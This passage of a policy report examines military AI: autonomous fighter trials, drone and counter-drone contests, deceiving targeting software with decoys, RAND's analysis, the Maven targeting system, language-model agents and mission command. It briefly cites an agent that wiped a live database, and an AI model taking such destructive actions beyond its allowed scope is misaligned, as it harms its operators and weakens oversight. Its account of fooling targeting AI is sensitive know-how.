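The program then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. In April 2024, DARPA and the US Air Force disclosed that AI agents had flown it against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over, but DARPA and the Air Force did not disclose who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the agents' split-second decisions depended on a great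 deal of slow human work.

In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the AI company Helsing let an agent fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises at longer range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles. On the last of three flights, the agent faced a real Gripen D. It maneuvered the aircraft and signaled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot. Both flight programs put software against a crewed aircraft, so neither tested two agents against each other in the air.

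### Drones against counter-drone systems

A counter-drone system combines radar, radio receivers, cameras and sometimes microphones. Its software distinguishes drones from birds, tracks each drone, and recommends jamming it, shooting it or ramming it with another drone. The attacking drone usually carries a camera and a radio link to its pilot. Some drones also have software that tracks a target after the pilot chooses it, so they can fly the last few hundred meters on their own.

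A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a person to decide what to do about it. But if twenty drones attack together and each decision takes ten seconds, an operator can deal with only seven before the other thirteen arrive. The number of drones, more than the speed of each one, pushes defenders to hand the decision to software.

The attacker's software also helps drones withstand jamming. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures do not come from a controlled test, but the mechanism is clear, because a drone that navigates autonomously no longer needs the link that a jammer would cut.

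Both armies in Ukraine also have a way to avoid jamming that requires no AI. Some of their drones unwind a thin fiber-optic cable and receive the pilot's commands through it. The cable limits range and can snag, but radio jamming has no effect on it, however fast the jammer's software is.

### Unfamiliar data and deception

Trained software works best on data that resemble its training data, so an enemy has good reason to supply data that don't. Scharre's examples from computer games show how narrow a machine's skill can be. OpenAI Five, a set of five agents that played the team game *Dota 2*, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But when an audience chose a poor set of characters for it, the agents kept using familiar tactics that no longer fitted. Each time the game's developer changed the characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to modify the model by hand, a process they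 called "surgery".

The poker program Libratus had a similar weakness. Its human opponents occasionally found situations that it had not worked out in advance and that it handled badly. The researchers ran extra calculations on those situations overnight, while the players slept. In a war, the enemy might keep attacking through the night and conceal which weakness it had found.

Deception deliberately exploits the same weakness. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's army trains for "counter-AI warfare". Its troops learn to change how vehicles appear to sensors, corrupt an opponent's data and overload the opponent's computers with noise. They also practice noticing when their own machines are wrong, which is just as important against an enemy with the same training.

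Running targeting software on a faster computer does not help it tell real launchers from decoys. Suppose an army has 20 real rocket launchers and 400 decoys, and the attacker's software flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the decoys. The software lists 19 launchers and 20 decoys, so about half of the strikes hit real launchers. If the army improves its decoys until the software flags 30% of them, the list contains 19 launchers and 120 decoys, and only 14% of the strikes hit real launchers. Software ten times as fast would produce the same list sooner. The attacker needs better evidence, perhaps from a second type of sensor that the decoys do not fool.

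AI may also help forces hide. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that technologies of misdirection are prevailing over the promise of a complete view of the battlefield. Their full article in War on the Rocks proposes "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. One idea is to add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic so that an enemy looking for fakes discards the real messages.

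In the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, the Australian strategy scholar Layton calls AI's main near-term military use "find and fool", and he gives finding and hiding about equal weight. AI picks out objects in a cluttered scene better and faster than people can, but it can be fooled in various ways.

A force can deceive an enemy without hiding anything. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* points out that the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army at Cannae and still misread what it would do. Software that correctly identified all his soldiers would not have fixed that mistake.

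### Ukraine and the second clock

Opposing algorithms compete on how quickly they respond and how quickly their makers can change them once the enemy has adapted. A response takes milliseconds or minutes, while changing a system in Ukraine often takes weeks. Ukrainian and Russian forces have also shortened the time from finding a target to striking it, but those gains last only as long as the sensors, links and weapons keep working.

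The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, is the best-known case. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6%. He also said a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Excalibur contains no learning algorithm, but software that relies on a radio link or a target's appearance can lose its value similarly.

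His figures allow a rough estimate of the value of faster adaptation. If the hit rate falls steadily from 70% to 6% over six weeks and each update fully restores it, the average hit rate is 38% with updates every six weeks and 59% with updates every two weeks. The same number of shells would then hit about 56% more targets, even though commanders decide no faster. This is an upper estimate, because real updates do not always fully restore a weapon's hit rate.

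The side that updates faster may still be at a disadvantage if its changes take a lot of resources. A drone workshop near the front can try a new frequency within days, but a large missile program may need months of testing and approval. A hurried update can also introduce a new fault across the whole force at once. The Pentagon's target for how quickly forces update is to get new commercial AI models to users within 30 days, about twice as long as Patt estimates a weapon's peak lasts.

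The war in Ukraine is only a partial guide to future wars, although the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), which draws on many visits to the front, treats it as the future of warfare already under way. The front has moved slowly for long periods, which gives engineers time to study the enemy's equipment and send out changes. A short war might end before either side completed a single update, in which case the systems each side had on the first day would matter much more.

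### RAND's four competitions

The broadest recent analysis is the RAND Corporation's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. It recommends that the US military use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, but does not list faster decisions among these uses.

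Their argument for quantity uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so a side's fighting strength is

strength = kill rate of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* pits 300 excellent fighters against 950 cheaper ones, with each excellent fighter nine times as deadly. The excellent force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper one has 950², or 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left. It may also cost less. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, and at that ratio 950 robots cost about a third less than 300 J-20s.

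The law also limits what a faster algorithm can achieve. If better software doubles each aircraft's kill rate, that is equivalent to having 41% more aircraft, because the law squares the number of aircraft but not the kill rate.

This result depends heavily on assuming that all the aircraft can join the fight at once. If they meet in separate duels, a force's strength is its kill rate times its number of aircraft. The excellent force then has a strength of 2,700 against 950 and wins with about 194 aircraft left. A large swarm therefore needs software and radio links good enough to let its aircraft fight together, and jamming those links could return the advantage to the higher-quality force.

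In the contest between hiding and finding, the RAND team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps get worse. It revives the idea of fog of war machines, which would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The team's stronger argument for persistent fog is that no computer can analyze information its sensors never collected. The team also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a weapon.

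By the same reasoning, the team expects mission command to survive. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and faster computers at both ends do not remove that difference.

The RAND team thinks AI could eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers by producing code with fewer flaws. It also warns that the defender's AI becomes a target, and that whoever takes control of it may gain the whole network. In the AI Cyber Challenge, machines repaired most of the planted flaws, which supports the forecast about defenders but does not test the warning. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also examines whether AI favors attackers or defenders, but it draws on a literature review, exchanges with leading authors and brainstorming, so it has no measurements to settle the question.

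Other writers expect speed to dominate. CNAS (2020) published a proposal for "algorithmic operations at near machine speeds" to make better decisions "faster than any adversary". *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) cites a forecast that people will mostly watch machines fight and only occasionally step in. War on the Rocks published an opposing view, that disruption and disorder are permanent in war and that the Pentagon should stop trying to connect "every sensor to every shooter".

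Scharre, who makes the most careful case for machines, reports that AI agents in computer games handled small units better than people did, even when programmers slowed them to human speed. The agents timed attacks precisely, kept track of the whole map and rarely made careless mistakes. If these advantages carry over to war, a force that neglects AI could lose badly, even if RAND's reservations about speed are right. But his evidence suggests that much of the advantage comes from coordination and accuracy, and it is drawn from games with fixed rules and reliable data.

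RAND's case also has weaknesses, since it relies more on models and history than on tests of current systems. Its estimate of how large an advantage quality can give comes from the German Me 262, a jet that was about nine times as deadly as the American P-51 in 1945. An AI-piloted aircraft might exceed that ratio, or the enemy might copy the software within a year.

The evidence that machine speed helps is strongest in contests that last seconds and give both sides clear data, such as a close dogfight or an exchange between a radio and a jammer. A force that leaves those decisions to people will probably lose to one that automates them, although two automated systems might also escalate a fight faster than anyone could stop them. Speed helps less when the enemy can stay hidden and choose when to appear, because a faster algorithm mostly has to wait. The better investments in that case are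 more sensors, convincing decoys and engineers who can change the software before the enemy adapts again.

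## Joining operations and intelligence in one system

In a traditional headquarters, the intelligence staff tracks the enemy and the operations staff tracks the force's own units, each in its own databases. To judge whether a battalion can reach a bridge before an enemy column, a commander needs both sets of records, and someone has to combine them by hand.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, a later director of the Joint AI Center, had done this work for decades as a Marine intelligence officer. He called it manual, very slow and "stovepiped", meaning that information moved up and down within one branch without crossing to the next. Breaking Defense reported that he recalled briefing commanders from slides made the day before, which did not show what the enemy was doing at that moment. Small units went into dangerous places without current intelligence. When one came under fire, it often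 had to wait by the radio while a headquarters worked out how to support it.

Under the earlier model of a target that moves away, an enemy unit that stays in one place for ten hours on average has a 9% chance of still being where a 24-hour-old slide shows it. Sending the slide faster would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from gathering and combining the reports.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found the same problem across the department. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which data reach an operations center on several screens and analysts retype them into another system. Different data formats and classification levels keep the systems separate. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven's team from its founding, estimated that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data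 and 3% analyzing it. By the bottleneck formula, software that gathered the data instantly would let them finish 33 times faster. But Cukor was speaking in an interview, not reporting a measurement, and if the true share was 80%, they would finish at most five times faster.

Fusion can also improve the decision itself. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planners used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately, then combine it in slides to see whether a course of action was feasible. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office joined the two data systems. According to GAO, planners can now see a supply problem while drawing up a plan and change the plan immediately.

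### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Pentagon calls the wider effort Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a 2019 concept for sharing data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides it into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and sharing data from every domain, "make sense" means working out what the enemy is doing and may do next, and "act" means deciding and passing the decision on. "Act" includes mission command, partly because communications may fail. In 2023 the department added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to include allies.

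Officials first promised to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now consider this unrealistic and unhelpful. Part of the difficulty is that connecting each of 100 sensors directly to each of 100 weapons takes 10,000 interfaces, whereas a common standard takes 200, one for each device. The strategy therefore calls for a "data fabric", a set of shared standards and interfaces that let separate systems exchange data.

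The strategy also anticipates "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", under which a commander would decide in advance what subordinates may do if a certain event occurs. Subordinates would not have to wait for approval, but the commander would have to decide without knowing the circumstances of the actual case.

CJADC2 is a concept rather than a system, and for years it had no money of its own. AFCEA's *JADC2 Begins With Intelligence* quotes Stuart Whitehead of the Joint Staff telling an intelligence conference in 2021, "I have like zero dollars." The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for planning strikes across the services. Maven has become the most widely used part of CJADC2.

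### One launcher's path through Maven

Project Maven develops both the Maven Smart System and the computer vision that feeds it. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor after Google left. The best public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and interviews. An invented case, a rocket launcher parked beside trees near a village, helps show how the parts work together.

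A drone films the launcher, and Maven takes in the video along with satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. People decide which sources to connect and get the owners' permission to use them. A source that stops sending data can mislead everyone, because an area with no reports looks much like one with no enemy.

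A computer-vision model then puts a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Analysts can correct a false box fairly easily, but if the model misses something, they would have to find it themselves, and there are too many images to search. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

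Next, the software matches the detection with other reports, such as a radio signal from the same trees, and the analyst judges whether they concern the same object. Fusion can help most at this step. In the earlier example of an army with many decoys, a list from one type of sensor contained 19 launchers and 20 decoys. Suppose a second, independent sensor responds to 90% of launchers and 10% of decoys. Keeping only the objects that both sensors flag leaves about 17 launchers and 2 decoys, so nine strikes in ten would hit a launcher instead of one in two. This gain depends on the second source being independent. If the second report is a written summary of the same drone video, it adds no evidence, though it may look like confirmation.

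The launcher now appears on a shared map with friendly units. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The map is only as current as the reports behind it. If launchers stay in place for an hour on average, a marker that is 20 minutes old has a 72% chance of still being right. A shared map also spreads mistakes, so two headquarters may agree about the launcher because both are looking at the same wrong marker.

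An operator can then nominate the launcher as a target. In Maven's Target Workbench, according to Hvylya, operators approve or reject targets and rank them by priority. Such a list can favor targets the software recognizes easily, such as a launcher with its distinctive shape, and may leave out more important ones, such as a headquarters in an ordinary house.

A recommendation tool ranks the available aircraft, artillery and missiles for striking the target, and the user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking can be wrong if the data omit, for example, that the nearest battery has promised its last rockets to another unit. ExecutiveGov reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the war with Iran had shown a need for a clearer view of the munitions inventory.

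Before a strike is approved, a legal adviser considers whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to the village would be excessive. The commander then decides. Software can display the no-strike zones, but someone has to keep them up to date. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

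The protection this gives depends on how long they have. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, on an Army goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour. At that rate, one commander would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty officers working in parallel would have 72 seconds. That may be enough time to reject an obvious mistake, but it is not enough to investigate who lives in the village.

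The user sends the order, a crew or weapon carries it out, and sensors record the result. Before the strike lands, the launcher may leave or a civilian truck may stop beside it. Afterward, an analyst must judge what the strike destroyed. If the analyst records a burned decoy as a launcher, the real one disappears from the map and the next cycle begins with false information.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigor or judgement. It gives considerable evidence on speed and staffing but no rates for wrong labels, missed targets or mistaken strikes. The conclusion may still be right, since analysts who spend less time collecting data could spend more time checking. Testing it would require error rates from before and after Maven was introduced.

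### More users and more uses

Maven spread quickly once commands had it. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, with much of the growth coming after the war with Iran began. Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a phrase also in the standfirst of *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

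In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also gave oversight of Maven to Stanley's office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office that November, as Newsroom America noted.

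The Marine Corps had limited Maven to certain commands and to SIPRNet, a secret military network. A license that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network their members may use. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, also reports that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. This puts operations information in the same system as intelligence. The Coast Guard is pursuing Maven too, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

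These numbers are good evidence that staffs want the system, though people also sign up for software because their superiors use it. Stanley, however, said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting supply data all the way back to the factory, which a war of several months would require.

Slow planning processes may offer more room for improvement than strikes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how decision-support software could help with ammunition resupply and the joint air tasking cycle, which assigns daily flights. Deliberate planning for those flights follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline. Staff work takes up much of that time, so doing it faster could shorten the timeline substantially.

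### Language models and their terms of use

Maven also gives users access to large language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build functions that use a language model. Another feature helps officials apply the rules on what they may share with allies, a process that is often slow.

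Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight hours each. People can therefore check only a small part of the summaries against their sources.

Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns in thousands of detections over time, help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Interpreting intent is part of what Boyd called orientation. An analyst can catch a mislabeled truck by looking at the image, but can't check a summary of the enemy's intent that way.

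An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. A fiftyfold gain across the whole cycle would require at least 98% of the original time to be work that software can speed up, which is implausible because the cycle also includes flight time. The official was probably describing throughput or a single step.

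Until 2026, Maven's language models were Claude models from Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. When the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude and the removal of terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court and had achieved mixed results when CSIS wrote its account.

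As officials describe it, Maven keeps a person in charge of each strike, so the restriction on autonomous weapons concerned possible later uses more than the existing system. The more immediate problem was the difficulty of switching vendors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not simply turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which, if any, would be used in Maven.

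### Agents that look for targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which it had announced in its January strategy. An analyst using Maven normally starts with a question or a detection. The new agents instead scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building Agent Network with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

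The department states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The agents still influence what officers see, as Watson described. If they find ten developments and present three, a commander can reject all three without learning about the other seven.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or piece of text, it produces. Sikka argues that when a task needs more operations than that, the model will make something up. His argument is a good reason not to let a language model calculate the flight paths of twenty aircraft by itself. It applies less to an agent that passes the calculation to ordinary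 planning software, although the agent may still send the wrong figures or misread the answer.

Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also cited a business whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for them. A defense intelligence security official outside the program was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge.

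### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

Maven grew from the top down, in large headquarters with good network connections. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to work for everyone from a single soldier to a corps, a formation of several divisions. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) presents it as a replacement for separate systems that each handled one function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace. NGC2 combines software with the radios, computers and data systems the software depends on. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026) describes this arrangement as four layers of technology.

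*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes how the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to examine sensor data, recognize possible targets and nominate them. The commander reviews the information and decides whether to order fire. Maven divides the work the same way, but the division's physical conditions are much harder. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, said storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level, while "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

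In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers from the division took part in a ten-day event in the Mojave Desert, largely to test NGC2. Officials called the event a success and said they would send parts of the system to more units, though DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some parts might not go forward. The equipment had problems in the extreme heat, and one general called the system "ready, but not done", according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*.

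A month later, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better schedule and cost information. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would get the system when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations but said the Army had already dealt with the scheduling problem. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* describes an earlier provision in the fiscal 2026 defense act to withhold half the program's money until the Army gave more details.

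### Secrecy, broken links and a single supplier

Data fusion depends on organizations that may be unable or unwilling to share their data. GAO found that overly restrictive classification significantly hinders the sharing of command data, and the people it interviewed knew of no one working on a solution. CJADC2's leaders said fixing the problem was beyond their authority. A satellite may therefore detect a launcher when a nearby artillery unit is not cleared to receive the data, however quickly it is processed. Intelligence agencies and combatant commands also manage data differently.

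Loosening the rules also creates a risk, because a spy or hacker who breaks into a system that combines many secrets can steal more of them at once. In September 2025, an Army technology official signed a memo about security flaws in an early version of NGC2. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army says it has since mitigated them.

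Broken links can cancel the gain from faster software. Suppose jamming leaves a brigade's connection working for ten minutes in every hour. A report that is ready at a random moment then waits about 21 minutes on average before the brigade can send it, which is longer than the 18 minutes the faster planner saved in the earlier example. Whitehead warned in 2021 that forward units would not always be able to reach distant headquarters for intelligence, so they would need to store and process some of it themselves. Local storage and processing make the system sturdier, but units cut off from one another will hold different versions of the shared map until the connection returns.

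The older alternative also has serious problems, because large, immobile command posts are easy to destroy. GAO describes a separate near-term Army upgrade intended to eliminate these posts. Dispersed headquarters are harder to hit but depend more on the links between them.

Computing power is another constraint. Mazol, the official who gave the latest user figures, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers. It is asking Congress to fund secure ones, along with computers in containers for units near the front.

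The military depends more on Palantir than on any one language model. Another company's model can in principle plug into Maven, but Palantir's platform connects the data, the map and the targeting tools. Officials from several organizations told GAO that they feared becoming locked into one vendor's AI software, without naming the vendor. Switching could then be expensive and require a lot of rework. However, a single supplier can make the parts work together, which the services' separate projects had repeatedly failed to do. Open interfaces would preserve more of both this integration and the freedom to change vendors, and GAO reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office was working on them with some success.

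More broadly, GAO criticized the Pentagon for having no framework to guide CJADC2 spending or measure progress. Several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Units that ran successful experiments had not shared their lessons widely, so others risked solving the same problems again. The three recommendations in GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) were still open in February 2026.

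Independent testing matters because demonstrations usually involve working networks and clean data. The Pentagon's test office judged an earlier Army system, the Command Post Computing Environment, operationally ineffective and unsuitable for soldiers, Inside Defense reported. That verdict does not apply to Maven or NGC2, which use newer software, but it shows that a command system can reach testing with problems serious enough to fail. A June 2026 GAO report found that staff cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee tests across the 173 programs on its 2025 list, according to a summary by Legis1.

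## Mission command when machines do staff work

A captain at a ford can see the current, the mud on the far bank and how tired the soldiers are. Little of this reaches a headquarters, which is one reason armies delegate decisions. Another is that radios fail, especially when an enemy is jamming them. Even when the radio works, asking for permission takes time, and the enemy may cross in the meantime.

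The US Army's doctrine publication on mission command, ADP 6-0 (2019), calls for decentralized execution "appropriate to the situation", so commanders may keep some decisions for themselves. When the situation changes, subordinates should show disciplined initiative by acting within the commander's intent without waiting for new orders. The doctrine requires competent people who trust one another and share an understanding of events. It also separates the "art of command", which covers judgement and leadership, from the "science of control", which covers the procedures and networks that support it (Wilcox and Metcalf, *AI Command and Staff*, 2026).

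Whether delegation helps depends on how fast and accurate each level of command is, and AI can change both. In this invented example, an opportunity lasts an hour on average and may end at any moment, like the rocket launcher's stay in the earlier model.

| Who decides | Minutes to decide | Chance of being right | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 5 | 70% | 64% |
| Headquarters | 40 | 85% | 44% |
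| Headquarters with AI | 10 | 85% | 72% |
| Captain with AI | 5 | 80% | 74% |

If neither the captain nor headquarters has AI, the captain should decide. If only headquarters has it, headquarters should decide, and if both have it, letting the captain decide is slightly better. But if the link to headquarters works less than about 90% of the time, and the captain does nothing without orders, relying on a headquarters with AI is worse than letting an unaided captain decide.

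### Sending more up and less down

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Sorin Matei and Kyle Reed argue that AI can strengthen delegation if armies control the flow of information. They think mission command works best when detailed reports go up and short directions come down. Staffs already work this way when they reduce a long analysis to the essential tasks in an order. Matei and Reed want software to take over this work in four steps:

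1. Units and sensors send up large amounts of raw data, such as drone video, reports and supply records.
2. "Condensation" turns the data into structured records. Computer vision labels roads, rivers and buildings. One type of database stores the links between people, places and events, and another finds items with similar meanings even if the wording differs.
3. "Distillation" turns the records into advice. Software agents compare courses of action, forecast shortages and make recommendations.
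4. Each unit receives only what it needs to carry out the commander's intent.

The article opens with a Ukrainian captain east of Bakhmut who sees a single important alert about an armored column stopped three kilometers away. He requests a strike without looking at the full video, while analysts at headquarters study the whole battlefield. The captain is fast because he sees less, but he can't tell what the software left out. He also has to request the strike, so he has better information but no new authority to act on it.

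The filter is likely to fail in the situations that mission command is meant for. If a captain's task is to hold a bridge, the software will send reports about the bridge but may leave out one about a ford four kilometers upstream, which seems irrelevant until the enemy crosses there. Captains could guard against this by searching the full records themselves, but that would bring back some of the overload.

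Matei and Reed's evidence from existing programs is mostly about processing speed and compatibility. Ukraine's DELTA system, for example, worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries in a NATO exercise in July 2024. To find out whether such systems strengthen delegation, an army would have to count the decisions junior leaders make without asking and track how those decisions turn out.

### The pull toward the center

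The same data can have the opposite effect. Matei and Reed acknowledge that a clear view of the battlefield may tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. A general who can watch a captain's mistake develop on a screen, and who will be blamed for it, has a strong reason to step in.

A general's attention limits how far command can be centralized. Spending five minutes on each of sixty companies takes five hours, so a general can closely direct a few companies but not all sixty. Software doesn't have this limit and could send every company new instructions each minute. Fuller centralization would therefore put a model in charge of the details, with the general approving its output in bulk. Matei and Reed cite a warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people's trust in reliable AI could effectively put it in command of human teams.

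RAND's argument that local knowledge will preserve delegation depends on how much of that knowledge sensors can send to headquarters. Drone video already shows a headquarters much of what a captain sees, but not whether the soldiers are exhausted or trust their lieutenant. Wilcox and Metcalf consider this kind of knowledge very important, and say that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops that no automated tool can replicate.

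They also raise a problem for delegation. A captain's initiative may require reserves, or resources that another unit needs. Someone with a wider view has to decide who gets them, and a shared picture helps because the captain can see the neighboring unit's situation before asking. An army could keep this benefit and still limit interference, for instance by letting headquarters watch everything but overrule a captain only for reasons agreed in advance.

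### Pfaff on who does the thinking

Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI moves part of a staff's thinking from people to machines, and that this matters more than the gain in speed. He watched the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting for four years. Once machines do much of the sorting and matching of reports, the staff spends more time asking what the reports mean and how much risk to accept.

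Pfaff's example is a group of armored vehicles in a valley, too spread out for a defense and too irregular for an attack. A model flags the pattern as unusual. The staff suspects a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defenses, and adjusts the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea. He calls this abductive reasoning, forming a plausible explanation for a surprising fact and then testing it.

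Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm in time. Pfaff thinks that machines are very good at puzzles but that commanders remain responsible for judgements about mysteries.

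A good record is a stronger reason to trust software that solves puzzles than software that plans operations. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Armies also carry out too few comparable operations, such as river crossings, to compare planning systems reliably by their success rates. If one system's plans succeeded 60% of the time and another's 50%, an army would need nearly 400 operations planned with each system to tell them apart reliably by ordinary statistical standards.

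Pfaff therefore wants to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He proposes three kinds of measure:

- Representational fit is how well the system makes the battlefield intelligible.
- Inferential fit is how well it helps people form plausible explanations.
- Adaptive fit is how far feedback improves decisions over time.

He recommends designing systems to make uncertainty visible, keep feedback flowing, preserve human judgement, encourage people to question the output, and warn users when reliance on AI is creating a new weakness. He thinks the side that adapts faster has the advantage, though he also writes that speed through the targeting cycle matters.

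Pfaff's recommendation that systems maintain "cognitive resonance" could backfire. The researchers he cites define the term as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A system tuned for this may tell commanders what they already believe, which would help an enemy planning a deception. Pfaff also warns that judging AI output by personal experience can reinforce bias.

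Wilcox and Metcalf go further and deny that generative AI can reason abductively at all. They describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists in training planned a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario and the students' papers did not mention Taiwan, and neither did the AI platform, Scale AI's Donovan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It also comes from an early system, since Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, in another exercise that month. The students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise shows the value of an experienced facilitator at least as clearly as a limit of AI.

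### Three replacements for the Napoleonic staff

Most Western headquarters still divide their staff into numbered sections, such as 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and 4 for logistics, an arrangement that goes back to Napoleon's army. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (CSIS, July 2025) that these staffs have become too large and slow. They propose three smaller designs built around AI agents, each based on the work of a sociologist.

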